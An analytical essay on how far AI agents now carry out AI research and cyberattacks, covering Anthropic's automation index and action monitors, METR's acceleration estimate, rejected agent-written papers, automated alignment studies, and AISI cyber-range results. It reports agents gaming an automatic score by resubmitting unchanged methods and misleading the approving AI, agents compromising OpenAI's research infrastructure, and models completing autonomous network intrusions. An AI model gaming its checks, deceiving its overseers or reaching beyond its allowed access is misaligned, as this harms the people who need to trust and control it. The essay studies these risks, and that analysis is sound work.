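AI appears much better at working alone when it is tested. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That is a 50% horizon for a different model, so we should expect a higher number. But test tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, whereas a researcher's request often depends on things she never wrote down.

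### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic measures its reliance on AI differently. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, describes the levels that matter most:

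| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involved |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, from identifying the problem to deploying a solution |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3, so most of the work was still done under close human direction.

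Anthropic reported these figures about itself. It built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model rating a record may miss the same problems that another copy missed while doing the work. Messages could also exaggerate an agent's role if researchers mention its successes but fix its errors without mentioning them.

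Even a perfect index would be a poor measure of how necessary the person was. If a project fails when any one part fails, someone who does 5% of the work may be the only reason it succeeds. For example, AL4 covers both an agent whose supervisor catches one fatal error a week and an agent whose supervisor never finds anything.

Anthropic's figures on oversight suggest that human attention is spread thinly. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the figures don't show how much ordinary research output people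 read, though nobody could read the full work of 30,000 agents.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Delegating more work to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the card's estimate of the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued with Rogero over how much weaker AI can contribute, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the same post.

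Estimates of the speedup were soon closer to twofold. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

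The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability.

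METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. This is less than a doubling, so METR's central figures are compatible with the finding for Opus 5.5. But both figures are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below 2.

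Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

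Anthropic has been close to its early warning threshold for months. In its August risk report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

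On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

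Other estimates are much larger. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. Anthropic also reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

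Staff at Anthropic told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, and McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If the estimate is roughly right, AI nearly doubled the pace of one of the world's leading laboratories while still needing people. This matters for the complementarity asymmetry because it strongly supports the claim that patching makes AI useful early.

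But this work is mostly aimed at building more capable AI. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. The company calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs more thought than computing power. Even so, very little of the speedup seems to go directly towards making AI safer.

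### Whether checking limits the gain

In the worked model's speed-up formula, delegating work saves no time if checking it takes as long as doing it. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured this constraint at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

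The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with further use. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

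The extra work looks substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance.

Reviewers could not keep up at the old standard. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times. If each reviewer had handled as many as before, and the same share of changes had needed a human review, the total could have grown only 1.5 times. The company got past this limit in two ways. Each reviewer took on about twice as many pull requests, and AI took over much of the reviewing:

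| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviews in total, though most of the added ones were approvals without a comment. The number of changes tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of changes without human review rose roughly ninefold.

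Checking would therefore have limited the gain if the company had kept its old standard, but the company dropped it. Any harm from dropping it is harder to detect. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that is hard to maintain, so they mainly rule out a sudden collapse in quality.

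This was an ordinary software company with an unusual enthusiasm for AI, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. AI research may be better placed because its engineers are more expert, or worse placed because its mistakes can be harder to notice. Bad code tends to crash or annoy a customer, while a wrong conclusion from an experiment can go unnoticed in a report and shape the next six months of work. If a laboratory reduced human review in the same way, it would probably notice the damage later than this company would.

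### What people still supply

In the worked model's terms, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now do most of the execution and supply much of the knowledge. People set the aim, do most of the high-level planning and some of the checking, and give the agents access to computers.

The researchers' share of the planning and checking seems to be falling. Anthropic's index suggests this, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic also looked at difficult moments in real work sessions where the engineer's choice had left room for improvement, and compared that choice with what Claude would have done. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Selecting moments where the engineer did badly favours Claude, so these results do not show that it has better judgement overall. The improvement over five months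 is more informative, if Anthropic picked the moments the same way each time. Claude remained clearly weak at choosing which problems are worth studying.

Intervention rates can be a poor guide to this trend. As agents improve, researchers give them longer and harder tasks, on which the agents need more help. Researchers could keep intervening in half of the longest tasks for years, even as each weakness disappeared and a new one replaced it.

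Researchers may help agents less because the agents have improved or because the researchers are busier. If the agents plan and check their own work better, an agent acting alone has those skills too, and the gap between useful and dangerous AI has narrowed. If the researchers simply have no time, the agents still have the same weaknesses and nobody is catching their errors. Lack of time seems to be at least part of the reason at the software company, where written comments per reviewer stayed flat while silent approvals doubled. Anthropic's index could rise for either reason.

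Faster research also shortens whatever safe period exists. If capabilities improve twice as fast, a safe period that would have lasted two years lasts one. Safety research might also speed up and make up for the lost time, but METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, and the conceptual part of alignment research is the hardest to define and check.

Access differs from the other skills because a developer can't train it into a model. Somebody has to provide it, or the AI has to take it. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI did not report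 how much the restriction slowed research, but the shift shows that a laboratory can restrict its most dangerous model while its researchers keep working with others. OpenAI had a strong reason to restrict Astra because it had discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

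## AI agents doing research with little human correction

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the research questions and step in when an agent goes wrong. In two studies from the summer of 2026, people did much less of this. Both studies mainly used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, agents that had to write original research papers produced two that experts rejected. In the other, agents that had to reduce known kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models did better than the ideas of experienced safety researchers. These agents received an automatic score for each attempt.

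### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers they could not look up. The questions came from papers that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent received each paper's main question without the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work like a conference submission.

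For one question, the agent had to find out whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its weights that researchers can measure and combine. The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate when the data change, and the correct answers often arrive too late for anyone to notice the drop in time. The agent had to design an alarm that used a distinctive property of these models to detect drops in accuracy without going off for harmless changes.

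Each agent had $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments, and a computer with full web access. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this help concerned the research questions.

The agents did all the engineering. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

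They still rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper scored 1, the lowest possible mark. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five weak skills. The table matches each of them with an objection that it probably explains:

| Objection | What the agent had done | Weak skill |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm paper claimed that no signal inside the model could help, after testing only a few | Dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never started afresh | Backtracking |
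| The personality traits looked hand-picked and the datasets were small | Settled on a method after 5 hours, having planned 42 hours of exploration | Judging what good research requires |
| The main measure of personality might be circular | Answered criticism with caveats instead of a better design | Creative problem-solving |
| The alarm paper tested too few real datasets | Left more than half of its model budget unspent | Managing time and money |
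| Both papers were dense and hard to follow | Ignored the length limits in its instructions | Following instructions over several days |

Good engineering can produce a useless result, as the circular measure shows. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then counted how often the models used words typical of that trait. A model could score well by learning the vocabulary without acquiring the trait.

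Kirgis's coauthors disagree about some of these labels, with one person describing a lack of creativity where another sees an agent locked into an early belief. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results openly, so they were not cheating.

The agents also had plenty of warning, because each could send its paper to AI reviewers and its own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance. The final AI reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms, but listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones. However, both papers were bad, so nobody can tell from these runs whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

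In the worked model's terms, the agents could do some of the checking. They were much worse at deciding to discard the work and start over, which is closer to planning. A supervisor who read the reviews on the second day might have made that decision in ten minutes. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, so we don't know whether it would have saved either paper.

### Whether unsupervised research depends on its weakest skill

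These results suggest that the agents' weakest skills limited their research, and that excellent engineering could not make up for poor judgement. If so, helping with only one of several weak skills should achieve little. The few times people did help, the results fit this prediction. After the request for clearer writing, the papers still scored 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. With the extra day, one agent ran a nine-hour test that failed, and the other finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

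After some pilot runs, the researchers also asked a different model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made broad changes based on single examples, much as the agents had drawn broad conclusions from small experiments. An AI may be a poor substitute for a human supervisor when it shares the agents' weakness.

But a conference's pass mark makes any project look more like a weakest-link task than it is. The rejected work had some value. The personality agent found that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more generally, which its reviewer had not expected. A researcher could also have reused the literature review and the code. Research therefore seems to be a weakest-link task when an agent must deliver a finished result that others can trust, and more additive when someone can take over an unfinished one.

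Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and says this could have influenced the design and the reading of the logs. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

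Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software around Opus 4.8 was to blame. The new agent found a real dataset with the right kind of change in it, which was better than the largely artificial data Opus had used. Otherwise it failed in similar ways, running experiments that were too small and contributing nothing new. It also managed money badly, though in the opposite way from Opus, using up the $3,000 in just over two of the six days. It spent most of the money on testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in one company's model or software explains the failures, but it adds no new research question.

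*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a larger sample, although the agents it tested are now old. On 461 tasks drawn from published AI papers, they scored 20–35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as design or implementation, but only 0.5% of complete experiments worked. Multiplying the success rates for each aspect would give roughly this result. For example, if an experiment has four parts and an agent gets each right 27% of the time, it gets all four right about 0.5% of the time. The scores for each aspect are not exactly probabilities, so the match is only suggestive.

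Other AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, papers are cheap to generate, and a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. A system can therefore have an occasional paper accepted even if each one has a low chance of success. That low chance may still be enough for a laboratory that can recognise the good papers.

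Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, conclude in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that if judgement remains a bottleneck, even a hundredfold speed-up of everything else helps only a little. The researcher's speed-up in the worked model could not exceed 5 for the same reason. They acknowledge that open-ended research may not be necessary for rapid progress. Efficiency gains in existing AI systems are easy to measure, and companies already use agents productively to achieve them.

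### Ten problems with an automatic score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do safety research that a computer can score. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. The agents could see what the others had tried.

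The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closes. On one benchmark (a standard test) it is

share of gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the score is zero. The score therefore depends heavily on the weakest result, so an agent could not score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

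According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all of the misbehaviours in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor called Petri.

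For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and learned from each result. Even without learning, the best of 150 attempts would look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

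On deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which results are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, and both worked in essentially the same way, by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

Chen and colleagues also tested human guidance by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that a starting idea helps little when agents can test a hundred others, although all the agents had first read the same human literature.

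### What people had fixed in advance

The agents needed so little guidance partly because people had already made many of the important decisions. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems and defined each as a specific behaviour. They selected the benchmarks and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each. They picked target models with room to improve, set the training budget, and wrote the rules, including a ban on copying answers from a stronger model. They also set a minimum standard for general ability, so that a method could not succeed by making a model useless.

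The researchers gave some agents a single benchmark to improve, to test how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. For resistance to hidden instructions in documents, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on one related benchmark and made results 12% worse on another. Similarly, for disguised harmful requests, three teams each improved greatly on their own benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no improvement on average on the others. Some methods taught the model to refuse more. In the worst cases, it complied with only 6% of harmless requests, and a separate check was needed to reject those methods.

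The automatic score replaced part of the human contribution, but the quality of the result depended on how well people had designed the score. In the speed-up formula, a good benchmark takes a lot of work at the start but reduces the work of checking, *v*, nearly to zero for every attempt after the first. That is worthwhile when agents will make many attempts, such as the 1,601 they made here, but not when a question will come up only once.

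A score can replace checks only on what it measures. A method could lower a model's result on any one test by up to about 11 to 13 percentage points and still meet the standard for general ability. The chosen methods reduced the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten met the standard. Each fall was within the margin of error, but falls in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance.

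People also had to anticipate cheating. An AI monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or misled the AI that approved each proposal. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

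Both studies relied on Opus 4.8, but the score may not explain the whole difference between them, because the tasks differed in other ways too. Chen's agents could try an idea in half an hour and did not need to be original. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, so a conference reviewer might well have rejected those methods too. However, other agents have also done well on safety problems with automatic scores. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several kinds of misbehaviour with minimal human help.

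Greenblatt hopes that controlled AIs can help to align more capable ones. In a relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Here Petri supplied both the score and the final result, so this is weaker evidence of general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks. Still, the experiment suggests that a weaker model can do some of this work on a stronger one, provided people know which misbehaviour to look for.

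### Errors that people do not recognise

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can patch it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research may fail at this step even if the AI is honest. The research could contain a systematic error that neither the humans nor the AI spots, and they would then wrongly believe that they had found a way to make the next system safe. If they had found no way at all, they would at least know that they had failed.

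Suppose an AI answers 60% of questions correctly, and a researcher accepts every answer except the wrong ones she recognises. If she recognises 90% of wrong answers, about 6% of the answers she accepts are wrong. If she recognises only 30%, about 32% are wrong. Having the AI try again after each rejection does not lower this share, and the share may rise if the AI learns what persuades her.

The rejected papers were relatively easy for people to check, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Anyone trained in science could have spotted some of the errors, such as treating a few failed attempts as proof that a task is impossible. But only a specialist could see that the alarm paper's proposed method was largely a copy of published ones, and there may be no such specialist for a new question about AI safety.

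Expert judgement is unreliable even in ordinary AI research. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Most of the reviewed papers had experiments that reviewers could examine. Conceptual alignment work, such as an argument that a training method will still be safe for a much more capable system, may offer nothing to test until that system exists.

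Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly to avoid this difficulty. The first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version drops "reliably" from the title and refers instead to evaluations specified in advance. The change is justified, since fallible humans choose the benchmarks. The revision also warns that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

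Carlsmith hopes, in part, that agents doing automated empirical research could improve methods for evaluating AI output, such as those for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. People could then use the best of these methods on conceptual work. This seems promising for mistakes that researchers can plant deliberately, because they can count how many a method catches. It is much less clear that the same method will catch mistakes nobody has thought of.

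Unrecognised errors probably hinder safety research more than attacks. An attacker, including an AI acting alone, can usually tell whether a stolen password works. An AI has less need of a person to check its work when a task gives such clear feedback, so the weak judgement that made the two papers fail may offer less protection against autonomous harm than it first appears to.

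## A simulated network attack with no human help

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far AI models get in attacking a company network when nobody corrects them. This task gives clearer feedback than research does. AISI uses simulated networks called cyber ranges, the best known of which is "The Last Ones". If autonomous harm depends on a model's weakest skill, a model that can do most of the steps should still fail to complete the attack.

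### How The Last Ones works

The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The AI starts with a foothold inside it and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. AISI planted a route to the database and divided it into 32 steps. Each step, such as gaining control of another machine, opens the way to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14.

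A run gets credit for each step it completes, so an AI that stops halfway scores 16 rather than zero. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same steps into nine milestones and tracks progress through them. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

The range is easier than many real networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In the worked model's terms, the range tests execution, knowledge, planning and checking, but AISI provides the access.

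### From half the attack to all of it

Early models made little progress. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average with a budget of 10 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget and 16 with up to 100 million tokens. Neither model ever reached the database.

In April 2026 AISI reported the first complete attacks. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of the same model saved later in its development finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, up from 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI result described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best in later tests, ahead of Claude Mythos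 5.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. One weak skill had stopped it before the later steps, so its ability in those steps was unknown. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

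### How much each step matters

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that success on one has no effect on the others. As in Kremer's O-ring model, the chance of finishing is then the success rate per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

On these assumptions, the newer checkpoint doubled the completion rate by cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%, a difference of about two percentage points. These estimates are rough. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, so some of the improvement may be luck.

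The real steps vary in difficulty, as AISI's figures show. If Mythos Preview had a 96.3% chance of completing each step and each run ended at its first failure, its failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They averaged about 18, which suggests that the harder steps come late. Steps also differ in length. In AISI's earlier paper, the best run by any of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32. The other ten would take the expert about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each of the 22.

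The same completion rate can allow very different amounts of uplift from patching, depending on how unevenly the difficulty is spread across the steps. If each of the 32 steps has a 96.3% success rate, the AI alone finishes 30% of the time, and a person who guarantees success on two steps raises this only to 32%. If 30 steps are certain to work and the other two each have a 55% chance, the AI alone still finishes 30% of the time, but a person who can do those two steps raises this to 100%.

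Success on one step also affects the next. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, notes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to order them or recover from their own errors. AISI's results fit this. Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest self-contained hacking tasks every time, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. Testing only the separate skills would have overstated how dangerous both models were on the whole attack.

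On the other hand, an AI can retry a failed step. AISI's earlier paper found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and that the person paying needed no technical skill. Spending more on tokens can therefore replace some human patching, at least where failed attempts don't alert anyone.

### What half an attack is worth

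An AI acting alone that completes 16 of the 32 steps has failed, because the data is still in the database, but those steps can save a skilled person time. The best early run covered 6 of the 14 hours of work. An attacker who could have done everything himself would have 8 hours left, a speed-up of 1.75 times. If checking the AI's part took him a quarter as long as doing it, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times. A novice would gain much less, since the remaining steps are the slow ones and he probably can't do them.

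So a score of 22 steps out of 32 can support two opposite judgements of risk, each correct for a different question. Someone worried about autonomous danger could say that the model had failed, while someone worried about misuse could say that it had saved an expert most of a working day.

The average number of steps also gives earlier warning than the completion rate. From August 2024 to February 2026, the completion rate stayed at zero while the average at a fixed budget rose almost sixfold. A government that watched only for complete attacks would not have learned about the danger until April, when the first model succeeded. However, these tests measure uplift only indirectly, because a real attacker has to understand what the AI has done before he can continue from it. The best evidence on how well attackers can do this comes from hackers who have worked with AI, such as the state-backed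 group that directed Claude in 2025.

The partner who finishes an attack could also be another AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model taking advantage of a different model's progress, which saved time and money. It warns that AI agents could do the same to a company that has only partly repaired the damage from an earlier break-in. If the two models are weak at different skills, each can make up for the other's weaknesses without any person knowing.

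### Astra and the Critical level

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at the level below, High, must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The stricter rule makes sense for autonomous danger, because a model that can attack by itself can do harm without being released.

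According to OpenAI, a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in this way "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. On this account, Astra no longer needs human help with planning or execution, but it may still need someone to give it access. OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

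The company was judging its own model, but AISI later provided outside evidence. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours in Engadget's headline, but the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

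GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model on The Last Ones, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If a few missing skills had completely blocked the older model, one would expect a jump from no successes to success on every attempt. Such a jump also means that a model's weakness in one skill can protect a network well until shortly before it no longer protects it.

In this field the protection seems to last for months. No model could finish an undefended 32-step attack in February, one could in April, and by September OpenAI had a model that it considered able to break into many well-protected systems. Each advance also involved a harder target, so the older defences were failing faster than these dates suggest. The next weakness could last longer, but AISI's failed prediction is a reason not to rely on that. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling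 every 8 months, then revised this to every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend.

Zero Energy also weakens the idea that an attack has one set of required skills. The Last Ones has a planted chain of steps, but on Zero Energy the models had to find their own way in. An AI that is free to choose can avoid routes that need its weak skill, so that skill limits only those routes and not the whole attack.

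On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This is surprising after the two rejected research papers, because the Opus 4.8 agents had shown poor judgement in using the same research skills. An AI that can't yet write an acceptable paper may still do enough research to break into a network. But Astra is a newer model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from hacking's clearer feedback.

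### Whether a range resembles a defended target

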